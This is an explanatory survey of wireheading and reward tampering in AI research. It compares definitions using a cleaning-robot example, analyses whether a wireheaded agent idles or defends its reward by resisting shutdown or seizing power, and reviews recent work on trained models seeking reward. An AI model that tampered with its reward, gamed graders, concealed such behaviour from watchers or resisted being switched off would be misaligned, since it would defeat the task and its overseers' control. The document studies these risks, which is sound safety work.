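The user wants diamonds and not rocks, so θ_d starts at 1 and θ_r at −1. But each number has its own tile on the grid and flips between 1 and −1 when the agent stands on that tile.

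Suppose there is one diamond and two rocks. An honest agent brings in the diamond and earns 1 per step. An agent that first steps on the rock tile can bring in everything and earn 1 + 2 = 3, while the user gets 1 − 2 = −1. An ordinary reward maximiser would choose the second plan if it had enough time left to benefit.

The remedy is to let the agent look up its reward function and score every plan by the current version. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation, and trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on self-modifying programs. The plan of stepping on the tile and bringing in all three objects is worth −1 per step under the current function, so the agent prefers to bring in only the diamond. The agent could still tamper with its future reward function, but doing so wouldn't improve its score.

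This remedy doesn't undo an accident. If something has already flipped the rock tile, the agent's present function rewards rocks, and it will collect them. Whether the agent tries to prevent such an accident depends on a further design choice. One version, like the realistic chess agent, foresees the effect of a changed function. It therefore protects the function from accidents and intruders, but also from its user. The other version, like the ignorant agent, lets the user change the function, but it would walk over the tiles if they lay on its shortest route, even though this would reverse its goals.

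An agent can also learn to tamper from accidents. Many agents learn to predict reward from what they have received, rather than looking up their reward function. Everitt and colleagues point out that such an agent might walk over the tiles by accident a couple of times, learn that this leads to more reward, and then start doing it on purpose. The behavior would then be active wireheading, even though the agent's design had not changed. A classification by the source of the change would put the first visits and the later ones in different categories.

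In the feedback version, the agent doesn't know at first whether the user wants rocks or diamonds. It can ask an expert, who answers correctly, or a fool, who approves of everything. Suppose there is one object of each kind, and the user is equally likely to want or not want each one. If the agent asks the expert and brings in only what the user wants, it earns 1 per step on average. If it asks the fool and brings in both, it observes a reward of 2, but its true reward averages 0. Everitt and colleagues also describe a robot that is trained by a user pressing a button on its head and learns to bang its head against a wall.

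One remedy is for the agent to plan as if future feedback would never change its goals. It then has no reason to seek out the fool, although it may still meet the fool by chance and believe what it hears. Another remedy is to score plans by the feedback the agent would have received under a policy known to be safe, such as one that stays in the half of the grid where only the expert is.

In the input version, the agent and its reward function both receive only a view of the nine tiles around the agent. The agent can add fake diamonds to this view by visiting a special tile. The fakes move with the agent, so it can take them to the goal area and earn a reward for diamonds that aren't there. They would also block its view, so memorising the route first would help. The remedy for this version, which comes from Hibbard, is to base rewards on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of on its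 observations.

Majha and colleagues worry that an agent might edit its beliefs. Everitt and colleagues answer that their agents choose plans using their current beliefs about what would happen. An agent with accurate beliefs predicts that editing its memory would put no diamonds in the goal area, so it rejects that plan. It would have a reason to edit its memory only if its designer had told it to maximise the number of diamonds it will later believe are there.

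The new term, "reward tampering," caught on. Anthropic used it for an experiment in which a language model could edit code that controlled its own reward.

### Keeping the word for the signal itself

The researcher Leo Gao wanted to keep "wireheading" but confine it to one kind of interference. His short post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* (2022) separates four things that people call by that name:

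- Specification gaming, or reward hacking: the agent arranges the world so that its reward function gives a high value in a way its creators didn't intend.
- Reward function input tampering: it makes the function see what it would see in a good outcome, for instance by interfering with a sensor.
- Reward function tampering: it changes the function.
- Wireheading: it tampers directly with the reward signal going into the learning algorithm.

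Gao's examples of the last of these are setting the register that holds the reward and, in people, drugs that imitate dopamine. He describes specification gaming as caring about the real world in the wrong way, and the other three as not caring about it. Like Tyler's earlier scheme, the list separates the robot that edits its stored reward from the one that tapes over its sensor.

A commenter preferred to group the last three together because one design, an AI that judges plans by its present values, would prevent them all. Another commenter replied that this depends on what those values are. If the part of the AI that evaluates plans had started out as the language model GPT-3, it might give a high rating to typing a command that is supposed to make it feel amazingly good.

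Other recent papers use the word more broadly than Gao but still require the agent to interfere. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) describes an agent that receives a large reward whenever people are satisfied with something in the world. The agent may conclude that people were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can prove it wrong. It then has a reason to intervene in how the reward reaches it, which the paper says is "sometimes called wireheading".

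*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) applies the term to agents that manipulate the apparatus measuring their reward, and considers models that grade their own work. A post about the paper contrasts such manipulation with cases where the sensor works but the objective is wrong. The paper proves that if an agent can determine its own score, and a higher score always means more reward, then faking the score beats doing the task at every discount factor. The cleaning robot's choice depended on the discount factor because taping over the sensor took five steps without reward, a delay that a model avoids if it can write down a perfect score.

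### Definitions that describe a condition

Reference works for general readers tend to define wireheading by what has happened to the agent. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, describes an agent with a counter in its head that determines how satisfied it is. If "something reaches inside its head" and raises the counter, the agent counts as wireheaded, because it is now very satisfied without having achieved its goals. The "something" could be an intruder, an experimenter or the agent itself.

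The article then discusses an AI that wireheads itself, the case it says safety researchers sometimes worry about, and mentions "reward tampering" as an overlapping term. It also describes a powerful AI that is told to make people happy and does so by pumping them full of heroin. The people in this example are wireheaded passively, while the AI has an accurate picture of what it is doing and may not have touched its own reward.

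The Alignment Forum's *Wireheading* entry, from a wiki shared with LessWrong, begins with "artificial stimulation of the brain to experience pleasure". This phrase does not specify who controls the stimulation. The entry also gives a wider sense, covering any method that produces counterfeit utility by directly maximising a good feeling without achieving what people value. Its examples include cocaine, cigarettes and gambling. Like AISafety.info, it warns that an AI might wirehead people, possibly without their consent. It adds that an AI could also be vulnerable to wireheading, and would need something like an immune system to protect its measurements.

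### The definitions applied to the cleaning robot

The cleaning robot's five mishaps make the differences easier to see. Most of these authors never discussed such a robot, so the entries apply their wording to cases they may not have considered. "Arguable" means the wording could support either answer.

| Definition | Stuck sensor | Outsider's feed | Blind spot | Covered sensor | Edited reward |
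|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heinisch (2012), "wireheaded": exploits a gap between true and substitute utility | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Heinisch (2012), "wireheads itself": creates or looks for such a gap | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tyler (2012): gets utility directly, not through faked input | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hibbard (2013): raises its reward by its own action, like the rat | No | Arguable | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
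| Yampolskiy (2014): direct triggering of the reward system, chosen or forced | Arguable | Yes | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016): subverts its evidence or reward | No | Arguable | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| Everitt (2017): observed reward differs from true reward | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The 2017 paper on corrupted reward channels: an intelligent agent hijacks its reward | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
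| Herd and colleagues (2018): deliberately edits its motivations or picture of the world | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Armstrong (2019): manipulates a narrow measurement channel | No | No | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| Majha and colleagues (2019): corrupts its own parts for maximal reward | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Everitt and colleagues (2019), "reward tampering": modifies the reward process | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
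| Alignment Forum (2021), wider sense: counterfeit utility by any method | Arguable | Yes | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| Gao (2022): tampers directly with the reward signal | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022): intervenes in how its reward is provided | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AISafety.info (2024): something reaches in and raises the counter | Arguable | Yes | Arguable | Arguable | Yes |
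| *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025): manipulates its measurement apparatus | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Editing the reward is wireheading under every definition. The stuck sensor clearly qualifies only under Everitt's 2017 definition, and only while the floor is dirty. The outsider's feed is also a passive case, but it fits more of the definitions because an intruder who sends false readings is easier to compare to an experimenter with an electrode than a worn-out part is.

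Hibbard's entry for the outsider's feed is uncertain because a robot that follows the intruder's route resembles the rat. In both cases, the agent's own movements bring the reward, but someone else provides the connection.

Whether the blind-spot case counts as wireheading under Armstrong's definition depends partly on why the robot stays in the corner. If it stays because it knows its sensor fails there, it might be controlling the sensor's surroundings, much as the weather AI does with its domes. That description fits less well if the robot stays only because a learning rule strengthened its last few movements. Two people who accept the definition could still disagree about the case until they know why the robot stays.

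### Why the definitions disagree

Each definition was useful for a different purpose. Everitt's 2017 definition is useful for diagnosing a broken measurement. The owner of the cleaning robot can apply it by comparing the sensor's readings with the floor, without knowing anything about the robot's plans, which helps when the owner can't tell an accident from a trick. But the definition gives no warning before the readings go wrong, and it puts a loose wire in the same category as a plan to cut one. It also requires somebody to know the true reward, which may be hard for tasks more complex than cleaning a floor.

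Armstrong's definition is also partly a diagnosis, because it depends on whether the channel still measures the goal. It also requires that the agent manipulated the channel, which excludes faults that need only a repair. The drawback is that an owner has to find out what the robot did before knowing whether to call the result wireheading.

Majha and colleagues, Hibbard, and Everitt and Hutter in 2016 wanted to predict what an agent would have a reason to do, so that designs could be compared before anyone builds them. A diagram with an arrow from observation to reward shows a risk even if no robot has ever manipulated its observations. This kind of analysis leaves out accidents, such as a jammed sensor, because the agent doesn't choose them. The 2016 model had to assume that accidents don't happen.

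An incentive also doesn't guarantee that an agent will act on it, and the diagrams can't show which goal an AI has learned. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an incentive for something if that thing contributes to the agent's objective, but they acknowledge that behaviour depends on the training algorithm, the data and chance. One reader of Armstrong's post went further and argued that training may give an AI some other goal that happened to correlate with reward. An AI trained to raise air pressure might instead learn to protect the Earth from cosmic rays, which thicker air blocks, and later enclose the planet in an iron shell. On this view, wireheading is the special case in which the learned goal concerns the AI's own workings, such as the number on its reward counter.

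The choice of remedy depends on which part the agent has altered. Locking the memory cell would stop the robot from editing its reward but not from using tape, while a second camera would help only against the tape. Gao's list and the division into function, feedback and input have the advantage of distinguishing these cases. When a commenter asked Armstrong why anyone should separate wireheading from other reward hacking, another reader replied that different failures may need different remedies.

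Categories based on remedies can change when the remedies do, though. The commenter who thought one design would prevent three of Gao's four problems saw no reason to separate those three. Everitt and colleagues note that input tampering can also be viewed as reward gaming, because a reward function that a picture of a diamond could fool was badly designed. Both schemes also cover only what an agent does, so they leave out the stuck sensor, even though a second camera would detect that as well as it detects tape.

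AISafety.info and the Alignment Forum wiki instead extend the human analogy. This keeps the term close to its origin in brain stimulation and makes it easy for newcomers to understand. It also covers human victims, such as someone an AI drugs without their consent, whom a definition limited to an agent tampering with its own reward excludes.

But the analogy can be extended in more than one way. Hibbard treated the rat's pressing of the bar as essential, so his version involves an agent that acts on its own reward. AISafety.info treated the stimulation inside the head as essential, whatever its source. The rat experiment includes both, so it doesn't show which one an artificial agent must share. It is also unclear what counts as a robot's head. Tape over a sensor reaches inside the head if the sensor is part of it, but if the head is only the processor and memory, the tape stays outside,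 as a blindfold stays outside a person's brain.

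## What a wireheaded agent does next: stop, or defend its signal

Most of those definitions depend on how the signal became high. People near a powerful agent may care more about what it does next, and "passive" and "active" can describe that too. An idle agent stops pursuing anything once its reward reaches the maximum, while a defending agent works to keep the reward there, perhaps by hiding the fault or preventing anyone from switching the agent off.

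Knowing who caused the high signal isn't enough to predict whether the agent will stop acting or defend the signal. The cleaning robot could do either, whether or not it caused the signal itself.

| Cause of the high signal | The robot is idle afterwards | The robot defends the signal afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Something other than the robot | Its sensor jams at "clean", and it stands still until its battery runs down | Its sensor jams at "clean", and it locks the technician out |
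| The robot | It tapes over its sensor, then stands still until its battery runs down | It tapes over its sensor, then locks the technician out |

A robot that locks the technician out isn't necessarily wireheaded, either, because it may be protecting a sensor that works. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes an agent that builds petrol or electric cars in a simulated toy universe. If some physical process there could corrupt the agent's reward function, the agent has an incentive to block that process.

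### Why an agent might stop

People who expect a wireheaded agent to become idle often compare wireheading to drug addiction. In *AGI and Wireheading*, an online forum discussion, one participant argues that an AI able to edit its own mind would addict itself to an easier reward, remove its penalties, and then be no more dangerous than an out-of-control drug addict. But the same participant notes that addicts do terrible things to get more drugs, so the comparison better supports idleness when the agent's supply of reward is already secure.

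Another participant thinks the outcome depends on whether a very high reward interferes with thinking. An intense high does this to people, perhaps because the brain's dopamine-based reward system is also involved in ordinary thought. If an AI had the same weakness, someone could switch it off. If it could still think clearly, it might seize control of the switch. The standard model of reinforcement learning has no such interference, because the reward is only a number and planning with a reward of 1 is no harder than planning with a reward of 0.

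There is also a mathematical argument for idleness. As with the stuck sensor, if the reward is 1 whatever the agent does, every plan is worth the same, and the agent has no reason to defend itself or to stand still. But this holds only if the reward would stay at 1 even after someone repaired the sensor or cut the power. If the agent expects to lose its reward in either case, plans that make those events less likely are worth more to it.

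A 2026 proposal to contain dangerous AI by wireheading it tries to avoid this problem by removing the agent's idea of a future. A capable AI would discover for itself that an internal simulation supplies reward faster and more reliably than the outside world. It would then have to collapse all its future reward into the present, until it could no longer represent a next moment. In that state it could not carry out a multi-step plan or protect a future self. People could check whether it had reached that state by sending it a series of inputs, which it would ignore if it had.

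The proposer concedes that no existing computer could do this. Corrupting the machine's clock would only crash it. Making the agent value the future less would still leave it processing inputs in order, so the test would fail. Trapping the agent in a loop of high reward would produce the silence the test requires, but the agent would still have something valuable to protect. The test also looks easy to cheat, because an agent that could still plan might deliberately not answer.

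### An agent that aims only to survive

Immortal agents could use the delusion box, which lets an agent rewrite its own observations, without penalty. Ring and Orseau then made the agents mortal by placing each agent's program inside the environment, which can read and rewrite it. They compared the reward maximiser with a "survival agent", whose utility is 1 at every step where its program is still the original and 0 otherwise.

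The argument uses a simplified case in which the environment can replace the reward maximiser with only one other program, a simpleton that always takes the same action and sets the delusion box to output a reward of 0. The reward maximiser can falsify its reward and still receive accurate information about the world. It can therefore get a reward of 1 for as long as its program is intact, and it gets 0 once it has become the simpleton. Its utility is 1 at exactly the same steps as the survival agent's, so the same behaviour is optimal for both.

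An agent that has blinded itself can't see threats coming. A goal-seeking agent generally has to replace its observations to use the delusion box, so Ring and Orseau suggest that it might first look for a safe state by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The prediction-seeking agent faces a worse dilemma, because it needs information about its surroundings to live longer, but gathering that information means making the prediction errors it is trying to avoid. The cleaning robot is better placed, since it can tape over its dust sensor and still watch for the technician with its camera.

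The proof-like part of this result covers only agents that already know their environment, though Ring and Orseau say it is reasonable to assume that learning agents would behave similarly. The result also does not imply that the agent would be aggressive, and a survival agent could look idle in an environment with few threats. Ring and Orseau also argue that such an agent will stop exploring in some environments. Suppose that whenever it takes a certain action, the environment deletes its program for one step and then restores it. Once the agent considers this likely enough, it will never take that action again, even if the action has since become harmless.

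### A box, a camera and a sheet of paper

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne ask how an agent would come to tamper with its reward. Their main example assumes that the designers can already measure what they want. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

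To choose good actions, the agent has to work out what its reward depends on. Two explanations fit everything it has received so far:

- The *distal* explanation is that the reward equals the number on the box.
- The *proximal* explanation is that the reward equals the number the camera sees.

The agent can test whether its reward depends on the number the box displays or the number the camera sees by putting a sheet of paper between the box and the camera. If the box displays 0.4 and the paper has a 1 written on it, the agent receives a reward of 1. That refutes the distal explanation, that reward depends on the box's display, and from then on the agent tries to control what the camera sees.

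In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, the interviewers asked Cohen whether the designers could teach the agent that the paper doesn't count. Cohen replied that the designers would need some way to mark those rewards as wrong, such as pressing a button. The agent could then adopt a new proximal explanation, that its reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone presses the button. This illustrates the research paper's general claim that an agent can never separate a message about its goal from what the message refers to. Cohen allowed that enough training of this kind might make the proximal explanation too complicated for the agent to take seriously, and he wanted people to study whether it would.

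The agent could also learn by accident, without the experiment. If a draught blew a numbered sheet in front of the camera, the agent would learn that its reward depends on what the camera sees. A participant in *AGI and Wireheading* describes an AI that receives reward for earning money. It may understand that the reward is a number in its memory and still prefer not to change that number, because doing so could stop it from earning money. But if a cosmic ray flipped a bit in that number, the AI might learn to value the number instead, and a passive fault would have given it a motive for active wireheading.

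The argument in the 2022 paper needs six assumptions:

1. The agent can form hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person could.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands when information is worth getting.
3. It doesn't start out considering the proximal explanation far less likely than the distal one.
4. It can test the two explanations cheaply.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out taking control of the reward, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it.
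6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat people who try to stop it, if winning is possible.

The first is the most disputed, because critics doubt that training produces agents that aim at reward. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen defends it by arguing that some tasks require an agent to investigate its reward. An agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each, has to find out in its first few attempts at each game what earns reward.

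Cohen accepts that other assumptions can fail, and he has designed an agent that violates the second. He expects the third to fail for an agent that only plays chess, since "I get reward for winning" is much simpler than a description of the Earth, a computer on it, and the program that decides who has won. The third is more plausible for an agent whose work already requires it to understand cameras and computers. The fourth is doubtful for an agent that optimizes only its next few rewards, because even a short experiment would take up much of that period.

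### What it is worth to stay switched on

An agent that has taken control of its reward does not necessarily defend itself afterward. An interviewer on Hear This Idea objected that editing a line of its own code would be easier for an agent than taking over the world. Cohen answered that this would not be enough, because the agent could set its reward to the maximum but would still predict that people would shut it down the next day.

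The value of preventing this can be calculated. Suppose a wireheaded agent receives a reward of 1 at every step, but after each step there is a probability q that someone switches it off for good. A later reward counts only if the agent is still running, so its expected discounted total is

V = 1 + γ(1 − q) + γ²(1 − q)² + … = 1/(1 − γ(1 − q))

Now suppose the agent can lower q from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The last column gives the largest number of steps it would go without reward to do this.

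| Discount factor γ | V when q is 1 in 1,000 | V when q is 1 in 10,000 | Gain | Steps it would give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 500 | 909 | 409 | 298 |
| 0.99 | 91.0 | 99.0 | 8.0 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 9.91 | 9.99 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The gain shrinks quickly as the agent's horizon gets shorter. With γ at 0.9, the agent wouldn't give up even one step of reward for it, but a wireheaded agent may not have to give up any. A robot with tape over its sensor receives 1 at every step while it barricades the door, whereas a robot that is still doing its job loses cleaning time. If barricading loses no reward and carries no risk, even a gain of 0.08 is enough to motivate it. The incentive disappears only when γ is 0.

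Cohen argues that the agent would guard against even very unlikely threats to its reward. When an interviewer on Hear This Idea suggested that the agent could just seal itself in and hold up pieces of paper, Cohen asked what would happen if a comet came. An agent that could raise its chance of getting maximal reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷ would do so. If failure meant losing the whole million years, the improvement would add about eleven months of expected reward.

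In an article for The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter conclude that the agent would want all the usable energy on Earth to build a fortress around its camera. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, this would leave people with no energy for needs such as growing food. That conclusion depends on the last two assumptions, that the agent can gain that much power and that it would win.

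One participant in *AGI and Wireheading* considers such measures overkill. The participant argues that addicts usually protect their habit by hiding it, and that an AI could do the same, or kill the first few people who reached for the switch until everyone else left it alone. Another participant replies that a winning chess player will still take a pawn if it raises the chance of victory from 99.999 to 99.9991 percent, because there is nothing better to do with the move.

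The chess comparison works for precautions that carry no risk, but attacking humanity would be risky. Suppose that hiding leaves q at 1 in 1,000. An attack would reduce it to 1 in 10,000, but has a 10 percent chance of failing, in which case people switch the agent off immediately. With γ at 0.99, the attack is worth 0.9 × 99.0, or about 89, and hiding is worth 91, so the agent hides. With γ at 0.999, the attack is worth about 818 and hiding only 500, so the more patient agent attacks. The less patient agent would also attack if its chance of success rose above 92 percent, so greater ability can have the same effect as a longer horizon.

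Hutter once compared AIXI, his model of an ideal agent, to a person who avoids hard drugs. In a 2024 talk on the safety of superintelligence, he conjectured that if such an agent did wirehead, it would continue to preserve itself, including by acquiring resources and power, and he invited doctoral students to prove or disprove this. The agent might instead reduce itself to a simple loop that needs almost no resources, though if it planned far ahead, it would have reason to first secure the loop's hardware against being unplugged.

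### Designs that change the outcome

Whether a wireheaded agent stops or defends its signal depends on how far ahead it plans, what it must give up to defend itself, whether it can represent its own end, and how it values that end. Designers can try to change each of these, and limiting how far ahead the agent plans is the most direct approach. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) proposes an agent with no incentive to seek power in the outside world. The agent works in a sealed room with a human operator and cares only about rewards in the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, so anything the agent arranged outside would come too late to affect its reward.

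Another design discourages the agent from trying to wirehead. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, by Cohen and Hutter (2020), describes an agent that judges each plan by the worst result among the explanations it finds plausible. In one example, the agent is unsure whether its reward comes from satisfying its operators or from whatever someone types on a certain keyboard. Suppose that ordinary work is worth 80 under either explanation, and that taking over the keyboard is worth 100 if the keyboard explanation is right. The agent can spend one step without reward to find out which explanation is right, then choose the better course. With the discount factor γ at 0.99, this plan is worth 99 if the keyboard explanation is right and 79.2 if it is wrong. An agent that considers both explanations equally likely expects 89.1 from the plan, so it runs the test. The pessimistic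 agent counts only the 79.2, which is less than 80, so it keeps working.

This protection could fail after an accident. If the agent had already learned from a stuck key that its reward follows the keyboard, the reassuring explanation would no longer be plausible, and its pessimism would no longer give it a reason to please its operators.

It is less clear whether AIXI could recognise a threat to its own existence. *The Problem with AIXI* criticises AIXI for "immortalism", because it treats its mind as separate from the physical world. An agent that couldn't represent its own destruction would have no reason to prevent it, and might sit still while its battery ran down. However, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, find a way to represent death in AIXI's mathematics. Some of the programs that AIXI considers as explanations of the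 world stop producing output. The probabilities of its possible next observations can therefore add up to less than 1, and Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. If they add up to 0.98, the agent estimates a 2 percent chance of dying at the next step.

Martin and colleagues prove that, for a reward maximiser, dying in this sense is equivalent to receiving a reward of 0 forever, so whether the agent avoids death depends on the reward scale. If rewards run from 0 to 1, death is the worst possible outcome, and an agent that knows its environment will avoid certain death whenever it can expect more reward by surviving. Subtracting 1 from every reward would normally not change an agent's choices. Here it makes every reward negative or zero while death remains at 0, so an agent that expects only negative rewards will seek death.

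A wireheaded agent on the lower scale would have no reason to resist being turned off, because its maximum reward is 0, the same as the value of being off. If it were certain of receiving that maximum forever, it would be indifferent between continuing and being off. If it saw any chance of a lower reward later, it would prefer to be off.

The agent's experience also matters. Martin and colleagues show that AIXI becomes more confident of its safety each time it survives a danger, because it never observes its own death. Suppose it starts out considering two worlds equally likely, one safe and one with a 10 percent risk of death at every step. If it is still running after 50 steps, it will consider the safe world almost 200 times as likely as the other, even if it has only been lucky. Repeated failed attempts to switch it off could therefore make it less worried about the next one. It can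 still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

Martin and colleagues suggest using the lower reward scale as a safety device. An agent that preferred to be off would destroy itself once it was capable enough, so its designers wouldn't have to specify in advance what level of ability was dangerous. They acknowledge that such an agent would pose its own risks, and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself would be difficult. In a reply to the forum question *Has anyone reviewed Marcus Hutter's ASI Safety via suicide?*, one commenter argues that people build an AI because they have work for it, so they would probably try to keep it running. An AI that wanted to be off might then have to overpower them first.

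## Whether trained agents seek their reward: arguments and experiments, 2021 to 2026

Most of the agents in these arguments pursue reward because their inventors defined them that way. Developers of today's AI systems instead train a neural network with a reward signal, without programming in such a goal, and get whatever behaviour the training produces. A network that never learns to seek reward has no motive to tamper with its reward channel, though it might still do so by accident or out of habit.

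### Reward as a tool of training

In the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that people who expect trained agents to pursue reward have misunderstood what reward does. In his account, the training algorithm uses reward to strengthen whatever the agent was computing beforehand. Reward thus "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" rather than specifying what the agent should want.

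REINFORCE, one of the simplest training methods, illustrates the point. After the network takes action a in situation s, the algorithm changes the network's adjustable numbers, θ, by

α · (r − b) · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the network chooses action a in state s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move θ to make that choice more likely. The reward is r, b is a running average of recent rewards, and α sets the size of the change. A reward above the average makes the action more likely next time, and one below it makes the action less likely. The reward is used to change the network, but the network chooses its actions by π alone, whereas AIXI chooses by adding up the rewards it predicts.

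Turner's example is an AI that earns reward for putting trash away. Training strengthens its routines for recognising trash, going to it and disposing of it, and these may eventually amount to a goal about trash. An intelligent AI can work out that pressing its own reward button would strengthen button-pressing and lead it to stop putting trash away. Because it cares about the trash now, it leaves the button alone. Omohundro's book-loving agent protects its goal for the same reason, but Omohundro took the goal as given, whereas Turner tries to explain how training would produce one. Turner thinks this is also why most people don't wirehead. He expects intelligent agents to want reward to some extent, but less than they want other things.

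The formula shows only that a trained network need not seek reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the writer Gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. A model-based learner, for instance, can learn to predict reward and then choose the action it expects to bring the most, so reward is part of its rule for choosing actions. A language model might also come to seek reward without such a rule, because it was trained on a great deal of text about people and machines that pursue rewards.

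Another difficulty is that a designer's reward rarely matches the task exactly. Where the two differ, training favours an agent that tracks the reward, because that agent receives more of it. Critics also doubt that people are good evidence for Turner's view, since human desires may have sources besides reward.

### An agent that foresees a change in its desires

Steven Byrnes, who studies AI designs that resemble the brain, has argued that even model-based learners may avoid wireheading. Such a learner can predict the outcome of a plan, and it has learned to rate how desirable each outcome is. Reward trains these ratings, but the learner chooses between plans using its current ratings.

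Byrnes compares this to people avoiding heroin. Like Hibbard refusing methamphetamine, they can predict that the drug would change what they want, and they avoid it because of their present desires.

A person's desires can keep them from trying a drug, but the first dose changes those desires. A person whom someone else has drugged may therefore seek a second dose. Similarly, an agent that encounters a false reward by accident could begin to seek it.

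The protection also depends on what the agent already wants, so Byrnes's 2025 dialogue about an AI grabbing its reward button is less reassuring. Suppose people reward an AI by pressing a button. Because a press precedes every reward, whatever the task, the AI may come to desire the press more than any of the tasks. Even with foresight, it would then have no reason to hold back, because seizing the button would serve the desire it already has. Punishing it for reaching towards the button might only teach it not to reach while people are watching. The agent that Cohen, Hutter and Osborne describe, which discovers that its reward depends on the camera, has much the same motive.

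The disagreement is therefore largely about what an agent has learned to value by the time it can consider tampering. An agent that already cares about trash has a reason to keep the button from changing that goal, but one that has learned to care about the button would protect its goal by taking control of the button.

### From an accident to a habit

An agent can also start wireheading without foreseeing it, like the one in Everitt and colleagues' grid that walks over the reward tiles by accident and learns to return. Suppose the cleaning robot estimates that a day of cleaning is worth 8 and a day in the storeroom is worth 2. It wanders into the storeroom, where a loose strip of tape sticks over its sensor, and it receives a reward of 10. The robot moves its estimate for the storeroom halfway towards that reward, from 2 to 6. A technician removes the tape that evening. If the same accident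 happens twice more, the estimate rises to 8 and then to 9. The robot now prefers the storeroom to cleaning and will go there whenever it can.

Methods that adjust the probability of each action can have the same effect. A commenter on *Physics of RL*, a post about how patterns of thought spread during training, describes an agent that wireheads "a little bit randomly" and is trained to do so more often, until it reliably sets its reward very high and stops anyone from changing it. To use invented numbers, if each round of training multiplied the odds of tampering by 1.5, an agent that started at 1 to 1,000 would reach even odds after about 17 rounds and 1,000 to 1 after about 17 more.

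Turner's account is compatible with this. If reward strengthens whatever the agent was doing beforehand, then reward that follows tampering strengthens tampering, but the agent has to tamper at least once first. If the chance of tampering is one in a million per episode and training lasts 100,000 episodes, there is only about a 10 percent chance that the agent tampers during training. Once it has found the false reward, it needs much less luck to continue, as the earlier comparison between a corrupt and a sound state illustrates.

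The robot may never plan to deceive anyone, but by the end its own behaviour keeps the sensor covered, so passive wireheading has become active. A planner like the one Byrnes describes could prevent this by staying out of the storeroom, if it understood in time how the storeroom was changing its preferences.

### Why varied training could favour reward-seeking

Deliberate active wireheading requires a model that thinks about its reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, calls a model reward-seeking if it reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly, and distinguishes this from reward hacking. The boat that circled a lagoon for points was hacking its reward, but it was not reward-seeking because it had no concept of reward. A coding model that considers faking its test results but refrains because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking, even though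 it does no hacking.

An agent can seek reward without tampering with its reward channel, so reward-seeking isn't the same as wireheading. But it does give the agent a motive to wirehead if it gets the opportunity.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study when training would produce a reward-seeker. In each attempt at a task, the model's agent either thinks about reward or relies on task-specific skills. Whichever approach earns more reward becomes more common, and the agent gets better at an approach the more it practises it. In a single environment, thinking about reward can become the dominant approach because it works better from the start or because the agent improves at it faster.

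Training in more environments can favor reward-seeking over skills specific to one environment. If 1,000 training attempts all take place in one environment, a skill specific to it can benefit from all of them. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local skill can benefit from only 10, while a habit of considering what the grader will reward could still benefit from all 1,000, provided it carries over between environments. In the post's simulations, the less inclined a model is initially to think about reward, the more environments it takes before the habit dominates. This relationship is roughly linear on log-log axes.

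The result depends on the assumption that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as other skills. A commenter notes that arithmetic, which isn't reward-seeking, probably generalises well too. Varied training could therefore favour ordinary general competence, whether or not the agent is interested in the grader.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces "trait selection decomposition", a mathematical way of measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

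### What later training did to o3

A model that seeks to do its task well and a model that seeks a high score behave identically as long as good work earns a high score. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed models' beliefs about their graders to tell the two apart.

Højmark and colleagues made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. One copy learned that the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and that users preferred double ones. The other learned the reverse. If both copies then wrote code in the style they believed the grader preferred, the model counted as more sensitive to the grader than to users. The researchers chose such trivial features because neither style is better, so a model has little reason to choose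 one unless someone prefers it.

Their measure is

Δ = logit R₁ − logit R₂, where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R))

R₁ is how often the model uses a style when it believes that the grader prefers that style and the other party doesn't, and R₂ is how often it uses the same style when it believes the reverse. A positive Δ means that the model follows the grader's preference more often than the other party's.

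They first tested the method on versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, except that the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

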